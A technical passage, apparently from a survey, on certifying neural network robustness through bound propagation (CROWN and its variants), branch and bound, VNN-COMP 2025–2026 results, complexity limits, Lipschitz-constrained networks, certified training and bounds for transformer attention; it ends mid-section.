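The weakness of intervals shows up even without ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

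$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

and the second computes $z = y_1 + y_2$. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic puts $z$ in [−4, 4]. But $y_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $y_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$. They cannot both be 2 at once. The interval method treats them as independent and allows for a combination that no input produces.

These errors multiply with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals for some hidden layers of networks that classify handwritten digits. The final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. The looser bounds were still sound, but a certificate must show that the correct class stays ahead of the others, and an error of several hundred leaves no realistic chance of that.

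### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this loss by bounding the output with linear functions of the original input. In the example it substitutes backwards from $z$:

$$z = y_1 + y_2 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, and $z$ lies in [−2, 2], which is exact.

Substitution alone is enough for a network made only of linear layers. ReLU breaks the chain because its graph has a bend at zero. If a neuron's input $y$ can never be negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if $y$ can never be positive, the output is always zero. Verifiers call such neurons stable and handle them exactly. An unstable neuron has limits on both sides of zero, and CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines:

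$$\lambda y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU graph on $[l, u]$. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope λ that the verifier can choose.

To see the effect, put a ReLU on each hidden neuron in the example, so that $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$. The true range of $z$ is now [0, 2], while intervals give [0, 4]. With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper line for each neuron is $y/2 + 1$. Adding the two lines and substituting gives

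$$z \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The linear bound removes half of the interval method's excess. The other half comes from the straight lines, which lie above the ReLU graph everywhere except at the ends of the input interval.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until it reaches the input. It ends with one linear function below the output and one above it,

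$$A^{(L)}x + b^{(L)} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; A^{(U)}x + b^{(U)}.$$

The lower function is linear, so its minimum is easy to find. Over all inputs within an ℓ∞ distance ε of $x_0$, the minimum is $A^{(L)}x_0 + b^{(L)}$ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in $A^{(L)}$. To certify the cat picture, a verifier sets $f$ to the score for "cat" minus the score for one rival class, checks that this minimum is positive, and repeats the check for the other rivals. The verifier needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, so it usually bounds each hidden layer first in the same way.

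### Better slopes and smaller cases

Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but some choices give much tighter bounds than others. In the example, λ = 1 for both neurons gives $z \ge 2x_1$, which can be as low as −2, while λ = 0 gives $z \ge 0$, which is exact. The best slope depends on the property and on the other neurons, so no fixed rule suits every case. α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters, one or more per unstable neuron, and improves them by gradient ascent. The search can stop at any time because every intermediate setting also gives a sound bound.

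Better slopes cannot help with the upper bound of 3, since the upper line leaves nothing to adjust. Suppose that the property to prove is $z \le 2.5$. It is true, but the bound is too loose to show it. Branch and bound divides the problem according to whether an unstable neuron is on or off:

1. If $y_1 \le 0$, the first neuron outputs zero, and $z \le y_2/2 + 1 \le 2$.
2. If $y_1 \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs $y_1$ itself. The bound becomes $y_1 + y_2/2 + 1$, which still reaches 3, so the verifier splits this case again.
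3. If $y_1 \ge 0$ and $y_2 \le 0$, then $z = y_1 \le 2$.
4. If $y_1 \ge 0$ and $y_2 \ge 0$, then $z = 2x_1 \le 2$.

The first, third and fourth cases cover every input, and $z$ is at most 2 in each, so the property holds.

A lower bound on the last case shows what β-CROWN adds. There $z = 2x_1$, which falls to −2 if $x_1$ may be anything from −1 to 1. But $x_1$ cannot be negative in this case, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both at least zero and their sum is $2x_1$. β-CROWN brings these conditions back into the calculation with multipliers $\beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0$:

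$$z \;\ge\; 2x_1 - \beta_1 y_1 - \beta_2 y_2.$$

This holds throughout the case because subtracting a nonnegative quantity cannot raise the value. With both multipliers equal to 1, the right-hand side is $2x_1 - 2x_1 = 0$, so the lower bound rises from −2 to its true value, 0.

The multipliers mainly make verification faster, because the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that a graphics processor can instead bound thousands of cases in parallel using ordinary matrix multiplications, while gradient steps improve the slopes and multipliers together.

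A network with $k$ unstable neurons may have $2^k$ cases to check, so good verifiers try to rule out most of them early. BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN, turns the cases it has ruled out into extra constraints on the remaining ones. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, borrows a related technique from logic solvers. It records combinations of neuron states that cannot occur and skips every later case that contains one. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added a method for discarding parts of a case. Kaulen and colleagues quote the developers as saying it cut the total running time by more than half on one kind of control problem.

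How hard a network is to verify can depend more on its number of unstable neurons than on the function it computes. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but some stable neurons become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances in the 2026 benchmark built from such networks and their originals, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, solved only 78%. Smoothing would give the same certificate before and after the rewriting, because its queries return the same outputs.

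### One rule for each operation

The library auto_LiRPA, which underlies α,β-CROWN, represents a network as a computation graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a ReLU, and the links show which operations use each result. Adapting a verifier to a new architecture therefore takes one rule per operation.

The rule for each node rewrites a linear bound in terms of the node's output as a bound in terms of its inputs. The library starts at the final output and applies these rules backwards through the graph. Where two paths meet at a residual connection, it adds their coefficients, which preserves the information that both paths depend on the same numbers. Intervals lose this information.

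Convolutions and matrix multiplications by fixed weights are linear, so their bounding rules are exact. Each curved function, such as the sigmoid, needs its own upper and lower bounding lines, and attention is even harder to bound. Once every operation has a sound rule, the operations can be rearranged without a new proof. GenBaB, a later addition, extends branch and bound from ReLU to other nonlinear functions.

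Writing the rules may also be getting easier. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest, over two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, optimized slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It entered every benchmark, including those with transformers, and received no penalty for a wrong answer in the main track.

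### The contest on convolutional networks

The contest, VNN-COMP, gives each tool a network, a specification and a time limit. The organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and the leading tools use a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally total no more than six hours. The limit is 100 seconds per instance in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which use small photographs in 100 and 200 classes respectively.

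α,β-CROWN has won every contest since 2021. In 2025 it scored 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The 2026 contest, whose results the organizers presented in Lisbon in July, was much closer at the top. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. NeuralSAT's fall to fourth owes a good deal to penalties, which cost it all its points on two benchmarks.

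These totals only compare tools with one another, because the best tool on a benchmark receives 100 points even if it leaves many instances open. The share of instances solved is more informative, and the table below gives it for image networks in 2026. The last two rows are networks with very few inputs, which the next part discusses.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
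|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| MetaRoom (indoor robots) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Two-level lattice | 0.02–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

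An instance counts as solved whether the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample, so these percentages are not certified accuracies. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties and refuted 38. The benchmark's proposers removed pictures that basic CROWN could certify, which made the benchmark harder than a random sample. But they also used CROWN in training these networks, which makes them easier to verify than networks trained only for accuracy.

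A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It proved none of the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet properties, partly because easy pictures had been removed, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 of them, respectively. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so the CROWN and α-CROWN bounds were almost always tight enough there.

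The VGGNet16 result looks like the strongest evidence that verifiers can handle large networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the benchmark's properties, with an average of 20 minutes allowed for each. However, some of these properties let only a single pixel vary. At the other extreme, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes properties that vary more than 95,000 of the 150,528 colour values in the picture. It adds that the benchmark left out perturbations of the whole picture because they caused problems for the program that reads the specifications.

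According to the 2025 and 2026 reports, the properties instead cover up to all 150,528 values. Both reports link to the same collection of files as the 2022 report, so either the proposer later extended the properties or one of the descriptions is wrong. None of the three descriptions states how far each value may move. The result therefore shows that a verifier can compute sound bounds for a network of this size, but it does not give a certified accuracy to compare with smoothing's results on ImageNet.

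### Parameters and inputs

The cGAN benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters, some of which contain a vision transformer. Each consists of a generator, which draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, and a second network, which estimates the distance to that vehicle from the image. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. Only five numbers vary (the input distance and four settings for the surroundings), each within a small range.

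A verifier can divide a region with five dimensions into small boxes and bound the network on each. Cutting every dimension in half gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture would give $2^{3072}$, so the verifier has to split on neurons instead. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 cGAN instances. The lattice networks in the last row of the table have only two inputs, and five tools, including the black-box tool SobolBox, solved every instance, even though the largest network has 67 million parameters.

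Much smaller networks can be harder to verify when thousands of inputs vary. Kaulen contributed a benchmark of 60 robustness properties for seven-layer image networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve eighteen of them within 1,000 seconds. In the contest, which allowed about six minutes per instance, it solved 38 of the 60, the best result of any tool. Another benchmark uses traffic-sign networks with fewer than 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of them restricted to the values −1 and 1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and did not resolve the other nine.

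Parameter count still determines how much memory and arithmetic each bound requires, but the number of bounds a proof needs depends on how many inputs vary, how far they may move and how many neurons become unstable as a result. Verifying a 68-million-parameter network with five varying inputs is therefore little evidence that the same can be done for a language model of that size in which every token's representation may change.

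### What the complexity theorems rule out

Critics of complete verification can cite *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to the property being verified is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT problems from logic into networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all.

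A single ReLU neuron can check a clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - (1-b) - c\big)$$

is 0 when the clause above holds and 1 when it fails. Further neurons can detect any input that lies strictly between 0 and 1. An input that passes both kinds of check exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

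The contest includes 100 networks built this way from random problems with 2 to 100 variables. Half have a solution and half do not. Four tools settled all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how the time for the worst problems grows with their size. But it shows that membership of a hard class is a poor guide to the difficulty of a particular instance of moderate size.

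The theorems for transformers are stronger. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an idealized transformer, of the kind theorists usually study, accepts any input at all. If the transformer computes with numbers of fixed width, as real ones do, the question becomes decidable but is still NEXPTIME-hard in some settings. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that verifying properties of transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Unlike NP-completeness, these two hardness results prove, without an unproved assumption, that no algorithm is fast in every case.

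Both results concern inputs of any length, so they count against a general tool for proving that no text can make a model behave in a certain way. They do not settle how hard it is to certify robustness for one sentence or picture, because such a certificate fixes the number of tokens and lets each change only a little. With fixed-width numbers, there are only finitely many altered inputs, so a program could in principle check them all, though not in a practical amount of time.

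The theorems also don't rule out fast verification that sometimes gives no answer. CROWN's running time grows only polynomially with network size, and the difficulty of the problem shows up as loose bounds and inconclusive results. Smoothing avoids the theorems by proving a statement about a different function. But worst-case hardness does limit how much faster hardware can help a complete verifier. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, a machine that is twice as fast can handle only one more neuron in the same time.

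Experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks come close to that worst case. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six networks trained for certification, and it reached the 1,000-second limit on 5% of them. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a wider version of the seven-layer network was nearly two points more accurate on ordinary pictures, but its share of timeouts more than doubled, to 14.33%, and its certified accuracy was nearly six points lower, at 60.28%. The wider network may still be more robust, because its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% if all the pictures that timed out are robust. At a radius of 8/255, where training had constrained the networks much more heavily, widening barely changed the share of timeouts, which stayed at about 1.3%, but both networks classified fewer than 58% of ordinary pictures correctly.

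## The case for redesigning networks so that they can be verified

The networks in that experiment were easier to verify than most because their developers had trained them for certification. Some researchers would go further and choose a network's components to make verification easier. They argue that softmax and layer normalization are optional, so if verifiers can't handle an operation, a designer should look for a replacement that serves the same purpose. A designer can also limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, or include a verifier's bounds in the training objective.

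### Parts that a solver can encode

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) adapts the transformer to SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The user describes the network to the solver and asks for an input that violates a given property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds. These solvers handle functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, much more easily than exponentials, square roots or products of two unknowns.

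Softmax contains exponentials, so Somani replaces it with sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and turns negative results into zero. The threshold is chosen so that the resulting shares add up to one. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Somani also replaces GPT-2's smooth activation function with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant.

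Normalization, which requires a square root and a division, was harder to replace. Somani's substitute, BandNorm, adjusts the positive and negative numbers separately, using only functions made of straight pieces. It worked, but in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 it raised the loss, the average penalty for poor text predictions, from 3.134 to 3.318. Sparsemax and LeakyReLU together raised it only to 3.197.

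BandNorm also made verification harder, because the verifier handled one linear piece at a time and returned "unknown" if a perturbation could cross into another. When Somani retrained a small model with BandNorm, the verifier returned "unknown" for half of the inputs, even at a tenth of the intended radius, although no decision changed.

The July 2026 version of the paper therefore recommends removing normalization altogether. Somani started with the trained model that used sparsemax and LeakyReLU and, over 5,000 further training steps, replaced its 25 normalization layers one by one with layers that divide by a fixed number. These numbers could then be merged into the neighbouring weights. Replacing normalization raised the loss by only 0.0087. The whole redesign raised it by 0.072 compared with the ordinary model, or about 7% in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is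 about the next token.

### Proofs about circuits

Somani first tried the solver on a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model had learned to choose the quotation mark that closes a quotation and the bracket that closes a bracketed passage. For each task, Somani extracted a circuit, a subset of the model's connections that can do the task without the rest. The quotation circuit had three connections, and the bracket circuit had six.

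There were 128 possible inputs for each task, and the solver proved four properties over all of them:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program.
- Irrelevant parts of the input do not affect the answer.
- Every connection matters, because cutting it changes the answer for at least one input.
- The answer survives any change of up to 0.01 in each of the numbers that enter the model's last stage.

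A computer could check the first property by running all 128 inputs. The last property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many changes, though these are changes to numbers inside the model, not to the text a user types.

The same approach failed at the size of GPT-2. Sparsemax does not remove the products that make up the attention scores, and with 768 numbers per token, these products made direct encodings of the extracted circuits intractable. Small, exact circuits were also hard to find. A quotation circuit with 17 connections gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts, and the bracket circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, each of which computes its own attention scores.

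Somani then changed the model again so that a short program determines what the relevant attention heads draw on. The program uses only which tokens appear and where, and this change removed the troublesome products. The final quotation circuit has three connections, and Somani verified all four properties for it over 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

This is an exact result about a circuit inside a language model, but it does not certify the model. When Somani disabled both heads that now ran on programs, the full model still chose the right quotation mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because other parts of the network, which the proof does not cover, can do the same job. Somani does not claim that the original model works like the circuit or that anyone has verified the language model end to end.

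### From a margin to a radius

A limit on how far each layer can stretch a change leads to a guarantee for the whole network, and no solver is needed. Suppose that the network's list of scores $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in ℓ2 distance. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, the scores change by some list of numbers $v$ with

$$\|v\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The lead of the top class $y$ over a rival $j$ then changes by $v_y - v_j$. For a given length of $v$, the lead falls furthest when the whole change goes into lowering $y$ and raising $j$ by equal amounts, and it then falls by $\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|_2$. If $M$ is the lead over the runner-up, the decision cannot change within

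$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

One ordinary run of the network gives $M$, so the certificate takes very little computation once $L$ is known. Randomized smoothing relies on a similar limit, but gets it from noise instead of the architecture.

A large lead does not ensure robustness unless $L$ is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary 56-layer network has a lead of 10.2, but that lead vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula means a lead of only about 0.34. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the certified radius, because dividing them all by 100 divides both $M$ and $L$ by 100.

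The usual way to bound $L$ is to multiply the layers' constants. If each of 32 layers can double a change, the product is 2³², or more than four billion, even if the network never amplifies a change to a real input that much. For a picture with a lead of 10, a bound above about 1,800 is useless because the certified radius is then less than 1/255, which is smaller than one brightness step in one colour value.

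Designers therefore try to give every layer a constant of 1. The constant of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths, so their constant is exactly 1. A penalty during training brings matrices close to orthogonal but does not guarantee that they are orthogonal. Other methods compute each matrix from freely adjustable numbers, using a formula that always yields a constant of at most 1.

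Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant arbitrarily closely. So the restriction excludes functions that change too steeply, but it need not exclude accurate classifiers whose classes are well separated. The proof does not establish that training can find such classifiers.

### Why attention has no constant

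Attention is the main obstacle to applying this to transformers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. An example with three tokens shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers 0, $s$ and $-s$, and let the attention score of two tokens be their product.

The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token. It draws on all three equally, and its output is their average, which is 0. If an attacker moves it slightly above 0, its attention shifts towards $s$ and away from $-s$. The rate at which its output changes is the variance of the three numbers plus one third:

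$$\frac{2s^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}.$$

The rate is about 6 for $s = 3$ and about 600 for $s = 30$. No fixed $L$ is large enough for every $s$.

Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range, but the bounds on that constant grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains. Layer normalization keeps the inputs in range, but when a token's numbers are nearly equal, it divides by a number close to zero and greatly magnifies small differences.

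Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention with a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. It scores two tokens by the squared distance between them instead of their dot product, and applies the same weight matrix to both. But the bound on its constant still grows with the number of tokens. For an image cut into 196 patches and attention heads that use 64 numbers per token, the bound includes a factor of about 24 before the weights are counted. Over twelve layers, that factor alone multiplies the bound by more than 10¹⁶.

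### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models of up to 145 million parameters while keeping a bound in force throughout. They changed several parts:

- **Attention** divides its scores by a larger number than usual, which gives it a constant of 1 as long as the numbers it receives are small enough.
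- **Residual connections** take a weighted average of a block's input and output instead of adding them, since plain addition can double a change at every block.
- **Normalization** disappears entirely.
- **Weight matrices** may stretch their inputs only up to a chosen cap, which the training program enforces after every step.

To compute the bound, they work out how large the numbers in each layer could become, then use those sizes to calculate the most that each attention layer could magnify a change. The table shows the results of loosening the cap.

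| Cap on weight matrices | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model, no cap | none | 39.4% |

The model in the third row matches the ordinary one, though it needed four times as much training text, but its bound is too large to certify anything. With a lead of 10, the formula gives a radius of about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁵. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the average size of the change in the most altered token, which would shift the result by a few powers of ten at most. A bound of 10 would give a useful radius for the same lead, but the model with that bound predicts the next token correctly only about half as often as the ordinary one.

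The true sensitivity of the third model is probably far below its bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value it computed was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certificate can use only a proven bound, so this helps only if someone proves a tighter one. Depth is a large part of the problem. On Shakespeare's plays, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly and had a lower loss than a larger published baseline, although that baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

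### Vision models without attention

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) tried to convert pretrained vision transformers. It replaced their attention with the distance-based kind, then alternated between shrinking the weights and pulling each layer's outputs back towards the original ones. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) trained a network from scratch, without attention. It keeps much of a vision transformer's layout but passes information between neighbouring patches by shifting some of the numbers one place across. Its normalization subtracts the mean without dividing by anything. *LipNeXt* combines similar shifts with orthogonal matrices, and uses an optimizer designed to keep the matrices orthogonal during training.

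The table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, using the figures Menon and colleagues list for CertViT. That radius allows one colour value to change by 36 brightness steps, or every value in a CIFAR picture to change by about two thirds of a step.

| Work | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Verma | 41–91 million | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
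| Menon and colleagues | 49 million | 71.8% / 63.2% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| *LipNeXt* | 256 million | 85.0% / 73.2% | 57.4% / 44.1% | 45.5% / 35.0% |

Gupta and Verma lost nearly all of their certificates on the harder datasets because they kept attention. The networks of Menon and colleagues have Lipschitz constants of 192 on CIFAR-10, 47.7 on CIFAR-100 and 26.7 on TinyImageNet. With a constant of 192, an image can be certified as "cat" at this radius only if the score for "cat" is at least 38 above the next highest score.

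Those constants may be too small. Menon and colleagues multiply them by one minus the dropout rate, the share of the network's signals that training switches off at random. This is valid only if the finished network weakens its signals by the same factor, but the standard dropout layer in PyTorch, the software they used, does nothing after training. They also estimate how far each matrix can stretch its input, using a method that Brau and colleagues warn approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, $L$ comes out too small and the radius too large. Under a standard set of attacks, the network still classified 65.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which is at least consistent with the certified 63.2%.

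Brau and colleagues describe serious errors of this kind in the reference software for another Lipschitz method. The flawed software could certify 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits even though adversarial examples existed within the certified radius.

*LipNeXt* makes the best case for redesign at scale. Its largest network has two billion parameters and classifies 57.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, with 41.2% certified at radius 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 classifies 41.0% correctly, with 22.4% certified at that radius. Smoothing with an off-the-shelf diffusion model certified 54.3% at the same radius. These redesigned networks need only one run per certificate, but on ordinary pictures they are more than 30 points less accurate than the smoothing experiment's classifier used alone. Doubling the network to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius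 1 by only 1.3 points.

The loss of accuracy is much smaller on CIFAR-10. With extra generated training images, a *LipNeXt* network of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. More data may therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to the design, though with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

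### Training with bounds in the loss

Developers can also keep a standard architecture and train it to be easy to verify. Certified training does this using a verifier's bounds, so the loss it reduces is at least as large as the true worst-case loss, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains. Training on adversarial examples does not ensure that a network is easy to verify, because an attack may miss the worst case.

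With two classes, let $m$ be the verifier's lower bound on the lead of the right class over the whole perturbation set. The usual loss is then

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-m}\big).$$

If the verifier can only prove that "cat" leads by at least −0.4, the loss is 0.91. If it can prove a lead of at least 3, the loss is 0.05. Training therefore pushes the weights towards values that make the network robust and the bounds tight enough for the verifier to prove it. Many methods use interval bounds because they are fast enough to compute at every training step. Those bounds loosen quickly from layer to layer, so the network has to become simpler than the task alone would require.

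*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows how much accuracy networks lose on CIFAR-10 when they are trained to be verifiable. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, its method certifies 65.08% of images and correctly classifies 79.21% of unaltered ones. At 8/255, it certifies 35.84% and correctly classifies 53.69%. Networks trained only for accuracy correctly classify more than 95% of unaltered images. The seven-layer contest network trained for 8/255 had almost the same certified accuracy as this method at that radius and was 3.5 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images.

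Progress on the methods has also been slower than individual papers suggest. When *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the competing methods under the same conditions and tuned each properly, much of the newer methods' claimed advantage disappeared. It also found that constraining the network less was crucial, especially at large radii.

### Converting a model that already exists

A redesign would be far more attractive if it could start from a trained model. Somani's result is encouraging for normalization, which was removed from a trained network with little further training, but that network had used Sparsemax and LeakyReLU from the beginning. CertViT converted trained transformers, but certified only 2.3% of TinyImageNet images. The other designs require training a new network, and for a foundation model, only its developer is likely to have the money and data to do that.

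The developer would also have to accept a weaker model. On present results, the loss is slight if the aim is only to make the parts easier to encode, but nobody has used such parts to certify a whole model, even one as small as GPT-2. *LipNeXt* provides deterministic certificates for whole networks with two billion parameters, but they are all image classifiers without attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

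## Whether bounds stay tight through attention, normalization and smooth activations

Most models that people want to certify contain attention, normalization and smooth activation functions, and developers are unlikely to remove them to make verification easier. Sound bounding rules exist for all of these operations, but there is dispute about how loose the rules are and how fast the looseness builds up across many layers. Advocates of white-box verification can cite steady improvement in the rules since 2020, but most of the models in the experiments have six layers or fewer.

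### Products of queries and keys

To compute an attention score, the network derives a list of numbers called a query from one token and a list called a key from another. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products and divides by the square root of the list's length. Multiplying by a fixed weight doesn't loosen a verifier's bounds, because the result is linear. But in an attention score, both factors in each product depend on the input, and the graph of their product is a saddle that no plane can match.

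Suppose that a query entry $q$ lies between $l_q$ and $u_q$, and a key entry $k$ between $l_k$ and $u_k$. Then $(q-l_q)(k-l_k)$ cannot be negative, because neither factor can. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound on $qk$, and the other three corners of the box give three more bounds in the same way:

$$qk \ge l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k, \qquad qk \ge u_k q + u_q k - u_q u_k,$$

$$qk \le u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k, \qquad qk \le l_k q + u_q k - u_q l_k.$$

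These are the McCormick bounds. Each is a plane, so a verifier can substitute it backwards through the network, just as it does with the lines that enclose ReLU.

The average gap over the box between any of these planes and the true product is the half-width of $q$'s range times the half-width of $k$'s, so doubling both ranges quadruples the error. In GPT-2, each query and key has 64 entries. If every entry can move by 0.1 in either direction, the average error in a score is 64 × 0.01 / 8, or 0.08. If every entry can move by 1, the average error is 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so an error of 8 changes the ratio between two tokens' weights by a factor of about 3,000.

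The planes do worse when $q$ and $k$ move together. For example, if a token attends to itself and $q$ and $k$ both equal the same number $x$ between −1 and 1, their product is $x^2$, which is never negative. The first lower bound becomes $-2x-1$, which falls to −3 at $x=1$, and the second becomes $2x-1$, which falls to −3 at $x=-1$. The average of the two planes is −1 for every $x$. This is still loose, but much better than the −3 that either plane can reach alone, even though all three bounds are equally tight on average over the box.

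### Six years of better planes

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers in 2020, and it always used the first lower bound and the first upper bound above. A year later, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which tracks the possible values as a zonotope, a symmetric shape built from line segments that each represent one source of uncertainty. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT was notably faster than the 2020 method but did not certify more.

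Huang and colleagues let the verifier mix the two planes in any proportion and choose the proportions by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN chooses the slopes for ReLU. They tested this on classifiers that label reviews positive or negative. The models had one to three attention layers, with 256 numbers per token, and the attacker could change the numbers that represent one word. Compared with the 2020 method, the average certified radius rose by 0.3% to 10%, depending on the model and the distance. A query about a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds instead of 21.

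They also tried planes that touch a curved lower bound, which gave a smaller average radius than the mixed planes in all 18 comparisons. A little algebra shows that every such plane lies on or below one of the mixed planes, so it can do better only when the search for the best mixture goes wrong.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reach the same mixture by another route. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is a valid bound and tighter than either, and it equals

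$$U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

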